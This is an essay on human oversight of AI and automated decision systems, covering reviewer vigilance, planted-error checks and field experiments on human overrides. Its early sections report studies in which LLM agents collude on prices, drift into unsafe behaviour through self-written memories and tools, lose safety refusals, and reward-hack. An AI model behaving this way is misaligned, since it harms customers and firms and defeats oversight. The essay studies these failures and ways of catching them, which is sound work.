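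Language models weaken the objection about time. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on GPT-4 set prices, which rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. The models' weights never changed, but each agent wrote down plans and insights between rounds and read them before setting its next price. Small differences in the wording of the instructions, which no manager would connect with collusion, changed prices substantially.

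*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) suggests that firms could not reliably detect algorithmic collusion by looking for threats of retaliation. In the paper's model, one seller adopts a standard learning algorithm that is guaranteed to do about as well over time as the best fixed price would have done. A rival then chooses whatever strategy earns it the most against that algorithm. Prices end up near the monopoly level, although neither seller's strategy punishes the other for a low price. This is a mathematical result, so it doesn't depend on one simulated market, but it assumes that the first seller keeps its algorithm while the rival adapts to it.

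*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found two ways that simulated traders in financial markets came to collude. Some programs learned to retaliate. Others gave up aggressive trading after a few unlucky results and rarely tried it again, so they never discovered that it would have been profitable. This second group made the same kind of mistake as the lender that refused food-truck owners, except that the mistake makes money for all the traders who share it, so a firm that judged its system by profit would have no reason to look for it.

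### Agents that rewrite their own notes and tools

Like the GPT-4 pricing agents, many newer agents learn by storing text. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when agents revise their memory, tools, working methods or weights as they go.

In one simulation, an agent handled customer service for 100 rounds and kept a record of its actions and the ratings it received. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60 and then deteriorated abruptly. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. A shop that tracked only customer satisfaction would have thought the agent was improving. Ten test requests are too few to measure the deterioration precisely, but its cause is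 fairly clear.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models of the time 40 cases, each with a history in which some convenient action had earned good feedback. In more than 60 percent of cases, models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 repeated the convenient action against the interests of the customer or the firm. In one medical case, a patient had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and recommended deep breathing. Without the stored histories, none of the models did anything unsafe in these cases, so a firm that tested the model before buying it would have found no problem. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the experiment shows that a misleading memory can corrupt an agent's behaviour, but not how often ordinary work produces such a memory.

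Memories that have nothing to do with safety can weaken it too. A coding agent initially refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. It then worked through a set of software problems three times and summarised the strategies that had helped. With these notes in view, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Some of the change may have come from filling the agent's instructions with any advice on finishing coding tasks, rather than from what these notes said, but the consequence for a firm would be the same.

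Another agent revised its working method over 20 rounds of practice on programming problems. It settled on writing three answers and choosing among them. This seemingly harmless method favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a request for malicious software is likely to be the one that works. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent.

Agents that write their own tools can also use them unsafely later. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and could save the tool it wrote. It then got a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive built to write files outside the intended folder. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 percent of the time. In nearly half of these failures, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without the necessary checks. A firm that inspected every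 new tool before use would therefore have missed many of the failures.

Simple fixes helped only partly. Telling agents to treat memories as references, not rules, reduced unsafe behaviour in the cases with misleading histories from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered to 66.9 percent, still far below its original level.

All the models in these tests came out in 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be harder to mislead. GPT-5, one of the newest tested, consistently had the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour in the cases with misleading histories. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a strong model, had the highest, so greater ability alone does not seem to solve the problem. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han et al., 2025) reports a related drift in agents built on two small open models. Agents that at first followed their rules abandoned them after repeatedly earning more by breaking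 them, and in groups, successful violations spread from one agent to another.

### When mistakes correct themselves

The same methods often make systems better. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote a short note after each failed attempt on what had gone wrong, and read it before trying again. It solved 91 percent of a standard set of programming problems, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4 without such notes. The agent tested its code after each attempt, so it found out quickly when it had made a mistake. Even Wiener observed that tricks which beat the checkers machine early on could stop working once it had learned.

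Jackson and colleagues go further and argue that learning from real users makes reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working code, and if the reward captures what they want, a higher reward means a better model. Developers can then treat each hack they find as a bug report. Composer's gains with users, including responses about 10 percent faster, partly support this argument, but Cursor found the needless questions through its own monitoring.

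Learning corrects mistakes best when the person harmed can recognise the mistake and the system records their reaction. A programmer, for example, deletes a bad edit within minutes. But a customer who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to complain, and a refused borrower can't prove that they would have repaid the loan. A driver who pays too much for petrol may complain, but the station's software records a profitable sale.

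Coding agents are also taking on longer tasks, which changes the feedback they can learn from. Composer's users now usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for several hours between user responses, so that users judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Users can test more in a finished result, but by then the agent may have spent hours on a shortcut.

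## Do people who rarely step in still catch errors?

A programmer who returns to several hours of an agent's work has to find mistakes without having watched the agent make them. Operators of automated factories and aircraft faced a similar difficulty decades earlier, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the rest, which includes taking over when something goes wrong. An operator needs more skill than usual at such moments, but the automation has removed the practice that maintains it.

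Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency lacks that feel and must act on very little information. The first automated plants also relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and later generations would not have those skills. A bank that automates its ordinary loans has the same problem with the loan officers it hires afterward. Officers who have never assessed a typical bakery will find it harder to see what is odd about an unusual one.

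People who rarely step in may miss an error because their attention lapses, because they decide that a close look isn't worth the effort, or because they no longer know enough to recognise the mistake. A firm needs to know which of these has happened, because a rest break may restore attention but won't restore the knowledge needed to check a set of accounts.

### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

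Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log did not solve this, since they could copy out readings without taking them in.

Approving an agent's commands can become just as automatic. Anthropic measured this in a study before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

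Early in a session, testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests they stopped about 5 percent, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue and habit would both explain this fall. Some of it could also have occurred because careless testers approved requests faster and so were more likely to reach 50.

The testers would have added little as a second check. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If human and machine mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have stopped about 16, so these commands seem to have been harder for people too.

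Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a decision it wanted to make. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command could not damage anything of theirs. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and may have assumed that nothing in a test could do harm. Programmers protecting their own work would probably stop more dangerous commands, but even if they stopped three times as many, they would still approve most of them.

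Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of the sessions in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, but it comes from people's own projects.

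People search less attentively when what they are looking for is rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people find a smaller share of targets when 2 percent of images contain one than when half do. As a system improves and makes fewer mistakes, its reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of them. Review by exception partly counters this, because mistakes are more common among the cases sent to reviewers. In the earlier example of a lender that learned to separate out its doubtful loans, 21 percent of the loans sent to reviewers contained an error, compared with 3 percent of all loans. Its reviewers should therefore stay more alert than people who must approve every loan.

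### When inattention makes review look worthless

The consumer lender spends $8 on each review and loses $400 on each error, so a review pays for itself when the chance of error exceeds 8/(400d), where d is the catch rate. The table applies the testers' rates to this lender, but its figures are only an illustration because loan officers may well do better than people approving commands.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Review a loan if its chance of error exceeds |
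| --- | --- |
| 80% (the original assumption) | 2.5% |
| 17% (early in a session) | 11.8% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 14.7% |
| 5% (after 50 or more requests) | 40% |

A lender that measured a catch rate of 13.6 percent would be right to conclude that reviews below the new threshold no longer paid for themselves, but the errors would cost as much as before.

The calculation changes if the lender can improve the catch rate. Its 1,000 doubtful loans contain 210 errors. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of them prevent $67,200 of losses a month, while reviewers who catch 13.6 percent prevent $11,424. Restoring the original 80 percent rate would therefore be worth up to about $55,800 a month to the lender. A low catch rate may justify less review, better review or a different kind of check.

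### Plans and single commands

Claude Code's users rejected 3 percent of single actions and 39 percent of plans. These rates alone are not enough to conclude that people oversee plans better than single actions, because a rejection is not the same as a caught error. If exactly 3 percent of actions were wrong and users rejected those, their oversight of actions would be perfect. Users may also reject a sound plan because they changed their minds. To compare the two levels properly, researchers would have to plant flawed plans as well as dangerous commands.

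There are still good reasons to expect people to do better with plans, which arrive less often than requests for single actions. Users also know what they want, while the agent has to infer it. Bainbridge argued that nobody can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, so people can only judge at some "meta-level" whether its decisions are acceptable. She doubted that they could do even this if the firm had installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate. Her objection applies more strongly to a credit score than to a plan for a web page, because the programmer can usually say what the page is for.

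Developers already do some of their oversight in advance. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Besides watching agents and reviewing their output, these developers set limits beforehand and worked out plans with the agents. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. But an agent with a sensible plan to clear out old files can still run a command that deletes the wrong folder, a mistake that reviewing the plan would not catch.

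### Why make the effort?

Some reviewers could pay attention but have little reason to. Athey and colleagues analyse this problem by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model of bosses and subordinates. In their version, an AI gathers information for the firm, and the employee is the subordinate. The AI finds the firm's best option, worth B, with probability E. The employee finds the available options with probability e, which takes effort g(e) that rises ever more steeply with e. The employee's favourite option gives the employee b and the firm αB, while the firm's best option gives the employee only βb.

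Whoever has authority picks their own favourite if they know the options, and otherwise accepts the other's suggestion. The employee keeps working until the marginal cost of effort equals

(1 − E)b if the AI has authority, or

(1 − βE)b if the employee has authority.

Employees put in less effort when the AI is better, whether or not they have authority over the decision, because they can rely on it more. But employees with authority work harder than those without it, because their findings can change the decision even when the AI has an answer.

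Suppose a bank's AI finds the best loan half the time, α is 0.9, β is 0.5, b is 0.6, and effort e costs the loan officer e²/2. The officer then learns the options 45 percent of the time with authority to decide and 30 percent of the time without it. The bank expects to earn 0.68B if the officer decides and 0.635B if the AI does. It therefore does better with the officer in charge, even though the AI picks the bank's best option whenever it finds one and the officer never picks that option without the AI's help.

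A better AI can make a firm worse off. Suppose instead that b is 1, so that an officer with no AI would investigate every case and earn the bank 0.9B. If the bank gives authority to an AI that finds the best option 60 percent of the time, the officer's effort falls to 40 percent and the bank earns only 0.744B. In this example, the AI has to find the best option more than about 89 percent of the time for the bank to earn more than it would without the AI. A bank with a weaker AI might choose to make it even less reliable to keep the officer working.

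The model also allows for an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices the employee dislikes enough to work harder to avoid them. In an interview with Miller (2020), Susan Athey gave the example of a hiring manager who prefers people of a similar appearance. The manager may respond to an unbiased AI by reading every application, but only to build a case for the candidate they already favoured, so the firm can get more effort and still get worse decisions.

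In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested a related prediction on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications to select candidates with strong mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua could check their judgments against the candidates' real test scores. Recruiters received either no AI advice or recommendations from one of three systems, and those with advice knew roughly how accurate it was. In the table, the figure for each system is the average for recruiters with no AI plus the system's estimated effect.

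| AI advice | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.3% | 20 |
| Right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 |
| Almost always right | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters clearly spent more time on each application when they had the weaker of the two imperfect systems. Their one-point lead in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. They also did better on a ten-point score that accounted for their confidence, but that difference was only borderline statistically significant. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary by the HBS AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time spent but not for the decisions.

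In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, because the recruiters read nearly identical descriptions of the two systems. Collins adds that recruiters with the 85 percent system would have done better by accepting all its advice. Those with the 75 percent system spent ten extra seconds on each application and ended up about as accurate as the system alone. The experiment is good evidence that people put in less effort with a better AI, but it gives firms little reason to buy a worse one.

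### Looking without knowing what to look for

Effort does not help much if reviewers check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The programmers knew that these checks covered only basic functions, and in 65 of 71 cases they checked further, but they fixed only 28 of the defects.

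In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across all the tasks, programmers checked the code against a specific requirement in only 40 cases, and 35 of these checks produced evidence of the defect. In five of those 35 cases, the programmer saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

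Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Programmers who missed the defect still rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79 percent of cases, so a firm will learn little by asking its reviewers whether they are sure.

Experience also helps people resist bad advice, though not completely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

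These studies compare people with different levels of skill rather than following the same people as their practice lapses. They therefore show why losing skill would be harmful, but not how fast a loan officer or programmer loses it. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described their coding skills as "getting rusty" because AI now generated all their code.

### Can firms keep reviewers alert?

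Mitchell and colleagues summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer" and collect six groups of remedies. Some slow people down at important moments, for example by having them record their own decision before they see the system's. Others reserve approval for decisions that need judgement, or group related changes so that a person can review them together. Firms can also track whether reviewers are getting faster while the work gets harder, have them regularly practise without AI, and schedule breaks and rotations. Under the last group, reviewers should have the relevant expertise, should not benefit from approving, and should not have output targets that punish careful work.

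Role design can matter even when people are trying hard. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each. The experts often checked every answer themselves, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer definition of their job.

Firms have a further reason to act early if a system learns from its users, as Cursor's Composer does. Mitchell and colleagues warn that when tired reviewers approve work without reading it, training may count those approvals as successes. The system could then learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. But the remedies have drawbacks. Monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Users also tend to dislike designs that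 make them rely less on AI. The paper collects proposals without testing them together, so it doesn't show which combination would work.

The remedy with the most direct recent evidence is to plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar shapes. One experiment mixed in extra displays that always contained a target and showed students where it was after they answered. This raised the share of targets they found in the other displays from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, without increasing false alarms. Simpler remedies had failed in earlier research, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at.

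However, when students searched for two letters and the planted displays contained only one, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew people's attention towards similar shapes without making them search more of the display. If a lender planted loans with inflated incomes, its reviewers might therefore get better at spotting inflated incomes but no better at noticing that rising rents had made other borrowers risky.

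Airports have long used a version of this method, and many countries require it. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective because screeners might learn to recognise the fakes instead of real threats.

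Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting errors for reviewers to find partly avoids this problem if the firm reveals each error right after the reviewer's decision and never lets it take effect. This also seems better than deliberately using a less reliable AI, which would make more real mistakes.

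Planted errors would be useful even if they did not make reviewers more attentive, because they measure the catch rate. If the consumer lender added 40 known bad loans a month to its 1,000 doubtful ones, the extra reviews would cost $320 a month. Reviewers with a catch rate of 80 percent would stop about 32 of the planted loans, compared with about five at the testers' rate. The lender would soon know which kind of reviewers it had, at least for familiar kinds of error.

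Feedback may help as well. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. They did not check more often, but their checks were better aimed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and at least one participant had begun to suspect a trap. The effect of seeing the agent fail may also fade quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The latter result comes from only six people and needs testing in larger studies.

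None of this replaces practice at the underlying work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or using simulators where that was impractical. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in. A lender could have officers assess some ordinary loans without seeing the system's score. If each assessment cost as much as a review, 100 a month would cost $800. They would pay for themselves if they raised the catch rate on the doubtful loans by one percentage point.

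## Do results improve when people overrule the system?

A loan officer can correctly judge that a recommendation is wrong and still replace it with a worse one. The share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch doesn't measure how good their replacements are or how many sound decisions they make worse. To find out whether overrides help, a firm has to compare results with and without them, as a few retailers and lenders have done.

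### What a useful override requires

An override helps when the person knows something relevant that the system does not, and acts on it selectively. Suppose a system is wrong about 3 percent of loans, and that overruling a right decision does as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place. The officer should then step in only when the system is more likely to be wrong than right. That requires evidence about 32 times as likely to turn up when the system is wrong as when it is right. If the system's error rate falls to 1 percent, the evidence has to be 99 times as likely. News that the council is about to close the bakery's street might meet that standard, but a vague unease about the owner would not. The system was wrong about 21 percent of the doubtful loans in the earlier example, so for those, evidence four times as likely would be enough.

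Many overrides change a number instead of reversing a yes or no. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, give a condition for these. If ε is the error in the system's forecast and η is the person's adjustment, the new error is ε + η, and its variance is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2·cov(ε, η).

Every adjustment adds some noise, var(η). The error variance falls only if cov(ε, η) is below −½·var(η), so people must lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low reliably enough to outweigh that noise. If a system forecasts sales of 100 brake pads and only 90 will sell, a merchant who realises the forecast is too high but cuts it to 70 doubles the error.

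### Why simple comparisons mislead

When a bank's officers approve loans that its system would have refused, the fair comparison is with making no loan, which earns nothing. A higher default rate than on the loans the system approved doesn't show poor judgement, because the system refused these applicants for looking risky. Suppose the officers approve 100 such loans and 10 of the borrowers default, compared with 4 percent of those the system approved. If a repaid loan earns $1,500 and a default loses $10,000, the 100 loans made $35,000 and the overrides helped.

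Refused applicants leave no repayment record, so a bank that studies its past overrides will see results only where an officer approved the loan. *The value of Man in AI and Man* describes a small-business lender whose officers may approve loans that its AI rejects. The researchers study loans approved in 2024, so their data can include these overrides but not applications the officers refused.

The bank can solve both problems by drawing lots after an officer has proposed an override. Suppose officers want to refuse 200 loans that the system recommends. The bank refuses 100 of them, chosen at random, and makes the other 100 anyway. Because the two groups differ only by chance, the loans it makes show roughly what would have happened if it had also made the loans it refused. If 20 of the 100 borrowers default, the bank loses $80,000 on their group, so each refusal in the other group saved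 it about $800. If only five default, the bank earns $92,500, so each refusal cost it about $925.

### Experiments with stock and prices

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested the effect of overrides at a car-parts retailer. A tool recommended removing certain products from certain stores, and merchants could decide to keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15 percent of those stores and the merchant in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent.

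Merchants raised profits on products in the growth stage of their life cycle but lowered them on mature and declining ones, and the average combines the two effects. A growing product's short sales history is of little use for predicting future sales, but a merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age at which its parts wear out. For a mature product, the sales history probably contains most of what the merchant knows.

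A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result on average. Merchants there adjusted the sales forecast that went into the stocking algorithm, and the algorithm still chose the stock. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that this raised profitability by 4.92 percent compared with full automation. The adjustments easily met the condition for reducing variance, since they added about 2,361 units and removed about 4,130. It may be better for people to correct a system's inputs and leave its decisions alone, because a merchant who knows that demand will rise need not also know how much stock to hold in each store. But the comparison between the two experiments is only suggestive, because they covered different products at different times.

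Here too, most of the benefit came from a minority of products. When Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by the previous year's gross margin, the top fifth accounted for about 97 percent of the net gain, and adjustments lowered profits on several groups of low earners. Adjustments cut the average squared forecast error by about 60 percent on growth products, which made up only 3 percent of the range, but barely changed it on established products. Yet among established products, merchants changed the forecast for 79 percent of low earners, almost as high a share as the 82 percent for high earners. By the researchers' figures, adjusting only the top 30 percent of products would have produced about 7 percent more gain than adjusting everything, for much less work.

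At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers can override the algorithm by increasing the discount, but only by the same amount in every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials in which the company blocked proposed overrides at random without telling the managers who made them.

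| | First trial | Second trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides blocked | Only those predicted to do worst (bottom half) | All |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Effect on prices | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | No significant change |

The effects in the table are for products that managers wanted to discount further. The 237 percent figure is less dramatic than it looks because total profit started from a low base, as one half of the products in that trial would have lost money with the overrides in place. Two weeks is also too short to capture a possible cost of blocking overrides in fashion, since a coat that doesn't sell at a small discount in March may need a large one in May.

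In the second trial, the average of roughly zero again combined good and bad overrides. When Zalando blocked the half predicted to do better, profit fell. The company made this prediction by comparing the profit margin it expected at the manager's price with the margin it expected at the algorithm's. The comparison distinguished better overrides from worse ones, even though it relied on the same kind of forecast that the manager was disputing and so could have favoured the algorithm. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the good overrides worked partly by exceeding limits that engineers had placed on the algorithm, such as a maximum price change per week. A manager who knows the market can judge when such a limit is too cautious.

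Evidence from ordinary forecasting is similar but weaker, because it doesn't come from random assignment. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of products. Raising a forecast was more likely to do harm, while lowering it usually helped, especially when the cut was large. This may be because people lower a forecast sharply when they have heard bad news, but raise it when they are merely hopeful.

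### Hiring and lending

The best-known study of overrides in hiring, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), is observational. It covers 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Half the workers in these jobs left within about three months, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25 percent.

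The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible, so that managers with few green applicants would not seem to be overruling the system by choice. For example, if a manager with ten green and ten yellow applicants hired four greens and one yellow, the manager chose the yellow over six greens. That is six exceptions out of a possible 50, or 12 percent. The average across all groups of applicants was 22 percent.

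A manager whose rate of exceptions to the hiring test was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed about 6 percent less time. At the firms that measured output, exceptions did not bring in faster workers either. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test did not capture, those who made more of them should have hired better people.

Managers might still have been right about individual applicants. Hoffman and colleagues checked this with applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellows, a difference that could be due to chance.

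The data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The results held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes this explanation less likely. They also warn that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs, or where the manager later supervises the person hired. For the work they studied, the evidence against frequent exceptions is fairly strong, though random assignment would have made it stronger.

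*Rise of the Machines* reports an experiment in which a large American car lender randomly assigned each application to an algorithm or to human underwriters. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. People did about as well on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. The argument for review by exception assumed the opposite, that officers add most on unusual cases. The gap was widest where underwriters had most reason to serve interests other than the lender's, so incentives rather than skill may explain part of it. The experiment also did not test officers who see the algorithm's recommendation before deciding. Still, the results suggest that Upstart's decision to follow its model on individual loans is sensible in ordinary times.

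Costello, Down and Mehta come closer to testing overrides. They gave a random half of lenders a slider to adjust an AI credit model. The adjustments predicted how the lenders' portfolios would perform, so the lenders had information that the model lacked. But for opaque borrowers, about whom little public information exists, lenders without the slider predicted risk just as well as those with it. Bankers have long considered human judgement especially suited to such borrowers.

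### People and AI together

Laboratory studies have tested more broadly whether people working with an AI do better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results in a 2024 meta-analysis. The combinations beat people working alone, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), combining people and AI worsened results on decisions and improved them on creating content. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 on their own showed no overall effect.

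Most of those systems predated generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative systems, using AI agents to find and read the studies. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever of people or AI did better alone. The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments with widely varying results, and falls to 0.20 without the outliers. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

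This research rarely covers the newest models because experiments take time to run and publish. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), for example, tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. People answered 55.5 percent of questions correctly alone, and GPT-4o raised their performance by 24 percentage points on average. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, so people do not always make an AI's results worse. Whether a person's correction helps depends on whether the person or the model is better at the task, so correction probably helps on fewer tasks now that models have improved.

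That applies mainly to tasks where the person and the system have the same information. Participants answering test questions seldom have knowledge comparable to what the merchant knows about local cars or what the officer has recently learned about the street. Laboratory results may therefore understate what an informed employee can add, but the field experiments suggest that employees often intervene without such knowledge.

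### Does human judgement help most in new conditions?

The results for growth-stage products support the idea that people add most where the past is a poor guide, but new products are routine, and the pandemic was a larger test. Khoei (2025) compared car loans underwritten automatically with those underwritten by people, and found that default rates on the automated loans worsened substantially relative to the others. This is the best evidence that human judgement holds up better in a shock. It is weaker than an experiment, because lenders chose which loans to automate and the pandemic may have hit those borrowers harder in ways the comparison doesn't account for. The study also measures a change in relative performance, so automated underwriting may still have done as well as people or better.

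By contrast, *Confirmation bias* cites work by Liu and colleagues (2021) on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike those the AI had learned from. People working with the AI did no better on these examples than the AI alone. Unfamiliar cases worsen the system's performance and can also worsen people's.

*Models behaving badly*, published in the Review of Finance, describes how some online lenders to small businesses kept using their existing models in March 2020, with hardly any change in terms for the applicants most exposed to the pandemic. Then, apparently once they saw that the models were inadequate, many stopped lending instead of adjusting individual decisions. Offers fell to less than a tenth of their peak, although demand had risen and the applicants' credit quality had improved. Stopping protected the lenders from losses they couldn't estimate, but it also turned away sound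 borrowers, whom they might have served if they had been able to judge the new risks.

A case from finance shows how hard it is to judge such an intervention, even afterwards. Medallion, a fund run by the American investment firm Renaissance Technologies, trades on signals from computer models. In August 2007, mortgage losses forced several large funds with similar strategies to sell, which pushed prices against everyone who held the same positions. According to an account quoted in The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson* (2016), Medallion lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its value, within days, and executives feared for the fund. They reportedly stepped in and cut its positions. Bloomberg reported that Medallion still finished the month with a gain of 3.9 percent.

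If both figures are right, the fund rose about 30 percent from its low, and any position the managers had cut by then missed the rebound, so the recovery does not show that their cuts helped. The managers may have known why prices were falling, information the models lacked, but they could not tell from that when the selling would stop.

Average profit may also be the wrong test. Suppose a fund in that position has a 90 percent chance of a 30 percent rebound and a 10 percent chance of losing everything. Holding on gains 17 percent on average, while selling half gains only 8.5 percent. Many managers would still sell half, because holding on has a one in ten chance of ending the firm. An override like this is a form of insurance, so it can be a good decision even if it reduces profit nine times out of ten.

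### Which overrides to allow

A firm should allow an override when the employee can name a fact that the system lacks, such as the closure of the bakery's street. There is also a good case for overrides on new products, for large cuts to a forecast after bad news, and for overrides on decisions important enough to justify some effort. Where possible, the employee should correct the input and let the system recalculate. Someone also needs the authority to halt the system or limit its losses in a shock, without first having to prove that doing so will improve results on average.

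Firms should discourage other overrides, starting with routine adjustments to mature products and exceptions based on an impression from an interview. Managers also sometimes override a system to suit someone else. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who used a model to decide which products stores should stock. Only 7 percent of their overrides for company-owned stores removed a recommended product, compared with 37 percent for independent stores, whose owners often preferred to carry less. The stocking decisions for the independent stores were worse. Firms should also be wary of overrides made soon after a visible mistake, because a single error is rarely evidence about the next case. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that managers make larger adjustments after an AI system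 errs than after a traditional one does.

Every override is worth recording, along with the system's original decision and the employee's reason. *Against your better judgment?*, which surveyed 149 forecasters, recommends that managers justify adjustments in writing and that firms assess the results. Many of the organisations it studied did not follow such basic principles. Having to write down a reason discourages people from overriding the system on a whim, and it lets the firm later compare the results of overrides explained by "customer is closing a branch" with those explained by "seems low".

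A firm can't tell from its records alone what would have happened without an override. To find out, it has to decline some proposed overrides at random, as Zalando did. It shouldn't do this with emergency stops, or where a mistake could seriously harm someone. Declining overrides of ordinary discounts and stock orders costs little, and almost nothing if overrides make no difference on average.

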